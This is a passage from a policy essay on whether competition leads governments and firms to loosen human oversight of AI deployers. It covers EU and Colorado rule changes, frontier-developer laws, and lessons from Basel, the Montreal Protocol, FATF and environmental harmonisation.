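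The explanation that best fits the software records is the effort that checking takes. Reviewers commented on about as many changes as before, but there was so much more code that a smaller share of it got their attention. Reliability may have played some part, since the known measures of quality held steady. But reviewers gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as other changes, and people give less attention to work they have learned to trust.

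The effort that checking takes explains why reviewers fell behind, but not why the company let it happen. It could have trained more reviewers or merged changes more slowly. It may have feared losing customers to faster competitors, or judged that more human review would catch too little to be worth the money. The records would look the same in either case.

None of the studies described here compares deployers that have many rivals with deployers that have few, so none measures the effect of competition. Hospitals that use the same software to help read scans would suit such a study, because each has its own radiologists and a number of nearby rivals that researchers can count. The researchers would slip old scans with known tumours that the software had missed into the normal workload, and record how many the radiologists caught. Using one version of the software would hold its reliability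 constant, and the researchers could measure workload as the number of scans per radiologist.

Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities and differ in other ways, so the study should follow each hospital before and after a rival opens, closes or merges with it. Military hospitals, where many patients can't choose to go elsewhere, could serve the same purpose as the New York garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles. The researchers would need about 1,100 planted scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 75%. They would need more if radiologists at the same hospital tend to miss the same things.

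If radiologists caught a smaller share of tumours only at hospitals that had gained a rival, and their workload hadn't changed, competition would be the likely cause. If the share fell just as much at hospitals without rivals, a common standard for rivals would address the wrong problem, and the workload figures would show whether the radiologists had too many scans to read.

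## Whether governments are loosening the rules for AI deployers

If every deployer had to meet the same minimum standard, none could gain an advantage by dropping a required check before its rivals did. The European Union and Colorado both adopted laws with such standards for AI in 2024, but the main duties for deployers are not yet in force in either place. Both governments postponed them, and Colorado then replaced its law with a narrower one. Meanwhile, several American states have passed new laws for developers of the most powerful models.

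### The European duties and their new dates

The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use to make decisions about people. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting it too readily, interpret its output, override it and stop it (summarized in Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority to do it.

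Even trained staff can miss the AI's mistakes. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% came from relying on the AI too much.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

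The legislators said they postponed the original date because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They also said that keeping the date risked a significant increase in costs. Businesses had worried about the same delays, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

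Missing standards are a better reason to postpone a provider's duties than a deployer's. A provider may need a standard to know how to test and document its system, but a bank doesn't need one to appoint a trained reviewer who can overrule its credit software. The omnibus delays both sets of duties because it moves whole sections of the Act together. A deployer relies on the provider's instructions, and a duty that no authority enforces may achieve little, but legislators could have kept the original date just for the duty to appoint reviewers.

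The delay will also have effects after 2027. If a type of system is on the market before the duties start, the provider can keep selling it without any additional obligations until its design changes significantly. Providers of stand-alone systems therefore have 16 more months to launch products that qualify for this exemption.

The omnibus weakened one existing duty outright. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they need only take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators cited the burden on smaller companies. The change could matter for oversight, since American states that spent a larger share of their budgets on training bank examiners got stricter examinations.

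Other parts of the omnibus are stricter. It bans the use of AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban covers deployers as well as providers. The law firm Freshfields reports that negotiators dropped the Commission's proposal to stop requiring registration of systems that their own providers judge not to be high-risk.

On 11 February 2025, the European Commission also withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some lawsuits easier by adapting civil procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. Bauer reports that no successor is planned. Member states must still put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It gives claimants access to evidence and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But product liability falls mainly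 on the product's maker, so it does little for somebody whose bank used sound software carelessly. The withdrawal leaves deployers bearing a smaller share of the harm than the Commission had intended.

### Colorado's law before and after the rewrite

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the leading American law on deployers. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and called for risk-management programmes and regular impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

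In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later, a judge froze enforcement. The legislature then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

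The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. A deployer must instead tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and to tell them how to correct wrong data and request a human review.

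The act requires the person conducting that review to have training, relevant evidence and the authority to overrule the decision, and not to default to the system's output. But the deployer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define.

The act's effect depends heavily on how courts and the attorney general interpret "commercially reasonable." Suppose that reviewing a refused loan costs a lender $30 and prevents $100 of harm on average, of which the lender would bear $20. If a review is commercially reasonable only when it pays for itself, the lender can skip it, and the act requires nothing that the lender wouldn't have done anyway. If the phrase covers any review that the lender can afford, the lender and its competitors must all carry it out, which would prevent the race to the bottom that the first reading allows.

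Insurers and hospitals largely escape these duties. Insurers count as compliant in their insurance business if they already fall under a separate Colorado law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. Most of the act doesn't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make decisions about employment.

Enforcement looks thin. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's hours.

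One provision still gives deployers a financial reason to oversee such software. A deployer that breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws through its own use of the software can't rely on a contract that makes the developer pay the damages.

Colorado's rewrite of its AI law weakens oversight. The old law would have made deployers look for problems before they hurt anyone. Under the new one, human review begins only after a bad decision and only if the person affected asks for it, which many people won't do. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) instead describes the rewrite as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes.

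The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked Colorado's attorney general to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules. The attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

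### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal government has so far done more to threaten state AI laws than to override them with binding law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws. The same order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

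None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

The main proposals in Congress target state rules on developers rather than deployers. A House draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would not affect state rules for deployers. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting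 states keep any law more protective than the federal one. If the act passes, with or without her proposal, a state could still require lenders or employers to have people review AI decisions.

### Stricter rules for developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Europe, the omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments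 Enter Into Force* explains.

| Rules | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado, automated decisions | Deployers and their suppliers | Narrowed; due to start in January 2027 |
| California, automated decisions | Deployers | Due to start in January 2027 |
| Connecticut, AI and layoffs | Employers | In force since October 2026 |
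| EU, general-purpose models | Developers | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Due to start in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Due to start in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Governments are therefore adding rules for developers while loosening the two best-known sets of rules for deployers, but there are exceptions. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Connecticut now requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), although disclosure is a much lighter duty than oversight.

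The difference in cost may explain much of the pattern. Suppose that complying with a developer law costs each of ten companies $5 million, and complying with a deployer law costs each of 20,000 local employers, landlords and banks $20,000. The first law costs $50 million in total and the second $400 million. In a state with no frontier developers, companies elsewhere also pay nearly all of the cost of the first law, while local businesses pay for the second. Where the cost falls can't explain California's law, since several of the leading developers are based there.

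Laws on developers are also easier to implement quickly, because a company can publish a safety framework or report an incident before anyone has agreed on detailed technical standards. Alarming incidents increase demand for these laws. In August 2026, a congressman pushed for new language on containing AI systems in the FRONTIER Act after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

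The opposite pattern would have been easier to enforce, since a state can reach local deployers more easily than foreign developers. Hacker and colleagues also expect the large number of deployers to help regulators, because there would be no small group of big companies with a shared interest in lenient enforcement, and companies that obey the rules would want their competitors to obey them too.

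Colorado's experience casts doubt on that expectation. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups all pressed the attorney general to revisit his draft rules. Thousands of separate companies can lobby together through trade associations, and the Chamber of Commerce says it represents more than three million businesses. Companies that obey a rule have reason to want it enforced against their rivals, but before it takes effect, they may all prefer not to have it.

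### Whether this is a regulatory race

A regulatory race requires firms that might move and governments that respond. Many people in the technology industry feared that Colorado's 2024 law would make technology companies avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. That fear was about suppliers of technology more than about the hospitals, landlords and banks that use it.

Most deployers would gain little by relocating, because Colorado's law binds anyone doing business in the state. A lender in Texas escapes it only by giving up its Colorado customers, and one that earns $2 million a year from them won't give them up to save $100,000 in compliance costs. Employers that hire remote workers could avoid the law more easily, by no longer considering applicants who live in Colorado. Health-care providers have a reason to stay, because their exemption applies only if they operate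 from a location in Colorado. A clinic that moved out but kept treating Colorado patients would lose it.

There is also little sign that officials loosened the rules for deployers in response to rival jurisdictions. The preamble to the EU's omnibus doesn't name any. It mentions competitiveness in calling for standards that would help companies comply with several laws at once, but gives other reasons for the delay. In Colorado, the sponsors of the new act spoke of protecting consumers and "fostering a vibrant business environment", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. That phrase could reflect worry about losing companies to Texas or simply a wish for local businesses to do well.

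European governments have spoken openly about rivalry when discussing AI developers, though official explanations can leave out motives that politicians would rather not admit. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that in 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary self-regulation of general-purpose AI so that European companies could compete in the "global race of AI". A co-founder of the French developer Mistral warned that compliance costs could kill the company. The EU still kept its duties on developers in force, while postponing those on high-risk systems. If fear of foreign competition were the main cause of the postponement, the developers' duties would have been the more obvious ones to delay.

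Governor Polis's position offers a little more support for the idea of a race. By August 2025 he favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Kraus. He may have feared losing business to laxer states, since a moratorium would remove his state's disadvantage. But he may instead have thought such laws were a bad idea everywhere.

Pressure from the American government is easier to document. Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against efforts to implement the AI Act and planned tariffs in response to foreign digital rules it considered harmful to American companies. In Colorado, the Justice Department intervened less than three weeks before the governor signed the replacement law. This pressure comes from a more powerful government rather than from companies threatening to leave for a laxer one, so a jurisdiction with no rivals could face it too. It probably hastened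 Colorado's rewrite but did not begin it, since Governor Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024.

Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that critics immediately objected to the 2024 law's breadth, uncertain requirements and potential burden on Colorado businesses that adopt AI. Companies would make the same complaints even if they could not move elsewhere. In Europe, the late standards were a real obstacle for providers, but they were a weaker reason to leave deployers with no duty to appoint a competent reviewer.

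Lobbying and a regulatory race are hard to tell apart, because a company that wants a cheaper rule can complain about its cost and threaten to leave at the same time. An estimate of the cost would show whether the threat was plausible. Crenshaw objects that Colorado's attorney general has never published one, and argues for delay by asking for it. But an estimate could equally show that compliance costs most deployers far less than they earn in the state.

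## What has worked between governments

Governments that fear being undercut by one another can agree on a common rule, or accept one from a higher authority. But a government can easily sign up and still attract business by enforcing the rule half-heartedly. Coordination changes behaviour only if somebody notices weak enforcement and can penalise it.

### A federal floor under the American states

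The Clean Air Act of 1970 set a minimum standard for the American states. The federal government limits how much of each common pollutant the air may contain, and each state draws up a plan to meet the limits. If the plan is inadequate, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can write one itself, withhold highway money, or make new factories offset two tonnes of pollution for every tonne they add. Large polluters face tougher conditions in "nonattainment" counties, where pollution exceeds a limit.

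These limits apply to the air itself, so a state can't meet them by passing a strict law and ignoring it. They still leave some room for evasion. Many monitors used to run only one day in six, on a published schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou found that satellites recorded dirtier air on the other days.

The limits clearly affected industry. Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* cites a study by the economist Michael Greenstone, which found that polluting industries in nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs from 1972 to 1987 relative to those in other counties. That loss is evidence that states couldn't quietly waive the rules, though opponents of regulation can also use it. The figure overstates the national loss, because some of the work probably moved. If a factory with 100 jobs leaves a nonattainment county for a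 cleaner one, the gap between the two grows by 200 even though the country has lost no jobs.

The effect on the air varied by pollutant. Greenstone and Kenneth Chay found that soot and dust levels fell faster in nonattainment counties in the 1970s. But in *Did the Clean Air Act cause the remarkable decline in sulfur dioxide concentrations?* (2004), Greenstone concluded that nonattainment status explained little of the fall in sulphur dioxide.

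Federal minimum standards don't guarantee even enforcement, because states carry out most inspections and some match the laxer enforcement of neighbouring states. The standards also depend on the federal government's commitment to them, as the recent exemptions for 202 industrial facilities show.

### Harmonisation in Europe

In the European Union, national governments help write the common rules that bind them all. If a government ignores a rule, the European Commission can take it to court, and the court can fine it. In 2000 the court ordered Greece to pay €20,000 for every day it failed to deal with an illegal waste dump in Crete.

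Holzinger and Sommerer tested whether 24 mostly European countries had competed to weaken their environmental rules between 1970 and 2005. They chose 17 policies with a numerical limit or target, such as the amount of lead allowed in petrol, and counted each time a country changed a limit or target. Of 918 changes, 865 tightened the rule and 53 loosened it.

Their figures also allow a comparison between rules that the EU had harmonised and rules that it had mostly left to national governments.

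| Type of rule | Harmonised in the EU? | Changes | Changes that loosened the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels and vehicles (6 limits) | Yes | 569 | 19 |
| Emissions from large combustion plants (3) | Yes | 120 | 1 |
| Industrial discharges into water (5) | No | 133 | 23 |
| Motorway noise and recycling targets (3) | One of the three | 96 | 10 |

Sixteen of the 19 cases in which countries loosened vehicle rules were only nominal, because the countries had adopted a new exhaust test that gave higher readings. Excluding those 16, countries loosened harmonised rules in 4 of 673 changes, compared with 23 of 133 changes to limits on discharges into water. This difference is weaker evidence for harmonisation than it seems, because most of the looser discharge limits came from Mexico and eastern Europe. Several eastern European countries had kept extremely strict limits for their reputation and never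 implemented them. In the 1990s they replaced these with limits they might apply.

Holzinger and Sommerer also estimated what made countries tighten their rules. Their main estimate, which allows for income, energy use, political conditions and trade, implies that EU members tightened their rules about 39% more often than other countries. They found no clear effect of trade openness or foreign investment. For rules on production processes alone, the estimated effect of EU membership was similar but too imprecise to rule out zero.

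The EU often set common rules after countries had begun to adopt their own. Nine of the 24 countries limited sulphur dioxide from large combustion plants in 1983, and 14 did by 1987, a year before the EU acted. Harmonisation then brought in the countries that had not acted and made it harder for any member to return to weaker rules.

Companies sometimes asked for the common rule. In the 1980s a large German carmaker proposed to the country's environment minister that catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, become the norm, provided this applied across the whole EU. The company seems to have wanted to profit from its lead in the technology without competing against cheaper, dirtier cars. Holzinger and Sommerer compare harmonisation to a cartel, except that a court can enforce a law, while members of a cartel can cheat.

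Their count classes a country as having tightened when it sets its first standard, however lax, and gives small changes the same weight as large ones. It also covers only written rules, which can have little effect, as the unused limits in eastern Europe show.

### The first agreement on bank capital

Holding more capital to absorb losses makes a bank safer but usually lowers its shareholders' return, so a bank from a country with low capital requirements can offer cheaper loans than its foreign rivals.

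After heavy losses on lending to Latin America in the 1980s, American and British supervisors wanted their banks to hold more capital. The banks complained that Japanese rivals operated with much less. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard, which meant that foreign banks in New York and London might have to meet it too. Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, then negotiated a common version. In July 1988 they agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

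Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians pursued the Basel Accord on bank capital more to shift the cost of stricter rules onto foreign banks than to solve a shared problem. On that account, the agreement happened because two governments with huge financial markets had their own reasons to raise the standard.

The average capital ratio at large banks in the main industrial countries then rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a review by the Basel Committee, although investors were also demanding safer banks. One weakness of the text, which suited Japan, was that banks could count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. Much of that capital disappeared when the Tokyo stock market fell.

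The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision can't force a country to comply with its standards. Since 2012, teams of supervisors from other countries have compared each member's rules with the standards and published a grade. In 2014 they rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU suffered no penalty and kept its main departures from the standards for years.

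### How the last Basel package came loose

The committee completed its response to the 2008 financial crisis with a package agreed in 2017 and revised in 2019. Part of the package raises the capital that banks hold against market risk, the risk that the shares, bonds and other instruments they trade will lose value. Members planned to apply the package from 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have applied the market-risk rules. The United States, Britain and the EU have postponed them, and officials in London and Brussels have pointed to delays elsewhere.

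| Date | Government | What it did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EU | Postponed the market-risk rules to 2026 | The US had not said when or how it would act |
| January 2025 | UK | Postponed its package to 2027 | Uncertainty about the US; competitiveness and growth |
| June 2025 | EU | Postponed the market-risk rules to 2027 | Further delays in other large jurisdictions |
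| March 2026 | US | Proposed a version with lower capital requirements | A closer match between capital and risk |
| June 2026 | EU | Adopted three years of relief, to start in 2027 | Delays and departures elsewhere, particularly in the US |

The Bank of England said that delaying its Basel bank capital rules in January 2025 would allow "greater clarity to emerge" about American plans. Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year* reports that the Bank's deputy governor, Sam Woods, had warned Britain earlier that month against joining a "race to the bottom". The European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025) postponed the EU's rules to 2027, and in it the financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said that the EU would take no part in such a race.

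The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains why the EU could react so quickly. The EU's banking law allows the Commission to postpone or temporarily soften the market-risk rules if other countries depart significantly from them. By 2025 the Commission had used up its power to postpone, so it softened the rules instead. The regulation notes that Canada and Japan had gone ahead with the rules but gives more weight to countries with many international banks. The EU therefore followed its laxer rivals rather than its stricter ones, the asymmetric response that a race to the bottom requires.

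Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) describes the main form of relief, a multiplier that returns a bank's requirement to its old level. Suppose the agreed rules would raise one bank's requirement from €2 billion to €2.5 billion and lower another's from €2 billion to €1.8 billion. The first bank multiplies its new figure by 0.8 and stays at €2 billion, while the second keeps its reduction. Their combined requirement is €3.8 billion, less than under either the old rules (€4 billion) or the agreed ones (€4.3 billion). AFME (2026), which lobbies for banks in Europe, welcomed the decision.

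The American government moved for different reasons. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that excessive requirements restrict credit and push lending to companies outside the banking system. She called the departures from Basel modest and pointed out that the largest, which no longer lets banks use their own models to measure the risk of loans, makes American requirements higher than those abroad.

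Her colleague Michael Barr voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), he counted more than 20 material departures that weaken the standard. He said the proposals, combined with planned changes to stress tests, would cut the core capital required of the largest banks by 4.8%. Earlier American proposals would have raised capital requirements, by a projected 16% for affected banks in the 2023 version and 9% for the largest banks in the 2024 version, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

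The Basel text uses a standard formula to limit how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. In one departure from that text, the American proposal makes the formula's result the most a bank must hold against market risk. If the formula gives $10 billion, a bank whose model gives $6 billion can hold $6 billion, and a bank whose model gives $12 billion needs only $10 billion. Barr expected other countries to copy this and feared a "race to the bottom".

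There are signs that he was right to expect imitation. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the EU will start work on permanent changes to keep level with the United States. Britain was reviewing the American and European proposals before settling its own rules on banks' models, according to *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026). Bank of Montreal and UBS are already under the new rules, but even they think their regulators could still follow the softer American version (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*).

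Governments are still implementing the agreement. The EU has applied the rest of the package since January 2025. Britain's final rules take effect in January 2027, and the part on banks' own models for market risk follows a year later. Governments have loosened the rules most for trading, where a bank can most easily serve customers in another country. The Federal Reserve is due to vote on its final rules on 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

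Peer reviews of written rules also miss changes in supervision, which can weaken even in a country that has adopted the entire Basel text. *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (Barr, 2026) reports that formal warnings to the largest American banks about problems they must fix fell by about half between 2024 and the end of 2025. The share of large banks rated well managed doubled under a new, weaker rating system.

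### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in fridges and aerosols. Without trade restrictions, a country that stayed out could have benefited from other countries' cuts while its factories took over the customers that members' factories gave up. The protocol therefore bans trade in the chemicals between members and non-members, and restricts imports of some products that contain them. A non-member is exempt from the ban if it shows that it meets the protocol's limits.

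The threat of a trade ban becomes stronger as more countries join. Suppose switching to substitutes would cost a country $30 million a year, and it earns $100 million a year from exporting goods that contain CFCs, spread evenly over the world market. If members make up 20% of that market, staying out costs the country $20 million a year, so it stays out. At 40%, staying out costs $40 million, so it joins, which makes the ban more costly for the countries still outside.

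By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and its members have ended nearly 99% of production and use of the chemicals it controls. The effect of its ban on trading these chemicals with non-members is hard to isolate because the protocol had other advantages. Rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch, poorer countries had extra time, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The EPA also estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost even if the United States acted alone, so the largest market had little reason to defect.

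Anyone with the right instruments can check the results of the Montreal Protocol, because the chemicals it controls collect in the atmosphere. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Monitoring revealed a breach that no government had reported, though it took several years.

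The protocol's members also considered banning goods that contain no CFCs but were made with them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible, since a customs officer can't tell how a factory cleaned a finished board. Similarly, a letter refusing an insurance claim looks the same whether or not anybody read the file.

### Public lists of weak money-laundering controls

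The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes 40 recommendations, and officials from other countries visit each country to judge how well it follows them. FATF can put countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list". It asks governments to impose countermeasures against the few countries on its "black list".

Much of the punishment comes from banks. A bank that sends money to a listed country has to worry about its own regulator, so it asks more questions, charges more or refuses the business. FATF listed 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 all of them had improved their laws enough to leave the list.

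Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a study of 89 emerging and developing countries for the International Monetary Fund, found that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income, or $3.8 billion for a country with an income of $50 billion. Even a careful comparison may overstate the list's effect, because listed countries often have other problems that frighten investors. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime in the way FATF wanted.

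Changing practice has proved harder than changing laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But it rated nearly all the countries it had assessed as low or moderate at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. FATF can measure this because it changed its method in 2013 to judge results as well as laws.

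It also treats large economies more gently, or at least they have less to fear, because banks can refuse business with a small island far more easily than with the United States. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for identifying companies' real owners, but the country stayed off the grey list.

### Why some agreements held better than others

| Agreement | Who can see a breach | What a defector loses | Does a large market back it? | Does it cover enforcement? |
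|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Anyone who reads the air monitors | Highway money and control of its own plan | Yes, but federal support varies | Partly; states do most inspections |
| EU environmental rules | The Commission and people who complain to it | Court cases and fines | Yes | Partly, through slow court cases |
| Basel | Supervisors who compare the written rules | Little beyond a poor grade | Yes in 1988, less so now | Very little |
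| Montreal Protocol | Scientists who sample the atmosphere | Trade with members | Yes | Yes, because emissions reveal it |
| FATF | Visiting evaluators | Foreign money and easy payments | Yes, though large economies escape lightly | Yes since 2013, with weak results |

The size of the penalty explains much of why some agreements between governments worked better than others. FATF and Basel both rely on reviews by other governments, but only FATF's reviews routinely cost a country money, and countries that FATF listed changed their laws. Basel achieved most when America and Britain might have restricted access to the financial markets in New York and London.

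A large market can pull standards down as well as up. Other states followed California when it tightened its car standards, but European officials prepared to soften their bank rules after the United States softened its own. The EU's power to respond when other countries depart from the Basel banking standards made this easier. That power protected European banks, but it also allowed the EU to match an American delay without a new vote on the underlying law.

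Compliance needs to be visible even where penalties are severe. If nobody can tell whether a country is complying, the threat of a trade ban gives it a reason only to look compliant. That may be why FATF has had more success getting countries to pass laws, which evaluators can read, than changing what banks do every day.

### What AI deployers would need

Many rules on deployers need no international agreement. Hospitals, for example, can't easily move abroad, and a government that lets them drop checks on their AI mostly harms its own residents. That government may still choose badly, but lax rules elsewhere don't force it to. Agreements matter more where a deployer can serve customers from abroad or where its failures can spread to other countries. Both are true of a bank that lets AI trade without supervision. The reasons governments gave for weakening the market-risk rules also fit this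 pattern.

Restricting access to customers is the most promising tool, because governments already control that access. The EU's AI Act covers deployers outside the EU if people inside it use the system's output. Similarly, a country that requires human review of its residents' insurance claims could withdraw an insurer's licence for ignoring the rule, even if the insurer processes those claims abroad.

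Support from large markets is much weaker for AI rules than it was for financial rules in 1987, when the two leading financial centres both wanted a stricter standard. In 2026 the EU has postponed its main duties for deployers, and the American government is challenging state laws on AI. Smaller countries could still agree on a rule among themselves, but a deployer could give up their customers more easily than those in a large market.

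The hardest condition to meet is visibility. An air monitor can measure pollution without the factory's cooperation, and a bank's accounts at least show its capital. But a deployer's log of approvals doesn't show whether anybody read the files. An agreement that only compared written laws would miss careless review, just as Basel's reviews miss weak supervision.

Governments could test how well reviewers catch errors by planting some, as a careful client might do with a contractor. Supervisors in several countries would insert the same 200 faulty decisions into their insurers' normal work and publish the share that reviewers caught. If the true catch rate were 80%, the measured rate would usually be within about six points of it. The test would therefore expose a country whose insurers caught only half, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 80% from 75%.

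Such a test would need new cases each time, and the inspectors would have to keep them secret from deployers and from any official who might warn them. Officials from another country should choose some of the cases, because a supervisor that wanted to protect local insurers could plant obvious errors. No agreement on AI deployers yet works this way. The visits would cost more than comparing laws, but they would measure whether reviewers catch errors, which harmonised laws can't establish.

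## What has worked among firms

A government can give a deployer a reason to check its AI without prescribing the check. It can make the deployer pay for more of the harm its AI causes, or publish how well the deployer performs. Competitors can also agree on a standard, though they can just as easily agree to check less.

### Liability that victims can prove and firms can pay

In the insurance example, an insurer that bears a quarter of the harm drops a review that costs it $5, including lost customers, because the review saves it only $4. If stricter liability raises its share to half, the review saves it $8, so the insurer keeps the review. Its rivals face the same liability, so they also have more reason to review claims, and fewer customers will leave for a faster service.

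Liability is much less effective when victims can't prove what went wrong. Suppose courts make insurers pay in full for wrongful refusals, but claimants can prove only one in four. The insurer again bears a quarter of the harm and drops the review. AI makes proof harder because a claimant sees the refusal but not how the system reached it. The proposed European directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025 would have eased this problem.

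A firm also has less to fear from liability if it can't pay. Judson Boomhower, in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to obtain a bond, an outside company's promise to pay clean-up costs if they didn't. This made it harder for producers to escape those costs through bankruptcy. Among small producers, the rule substantially improved environmental outcomes and reduced output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so part of the improvement came from replacing weak firms. A similar rule for AI deployers might drive out some small companies that do careful work but can't afford the bond.

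### How insurers treat AI

Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, but it can also weaken a deployer's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. The effect on care depends on whether the insurer examines the deployer's checks and charges less for good ones.

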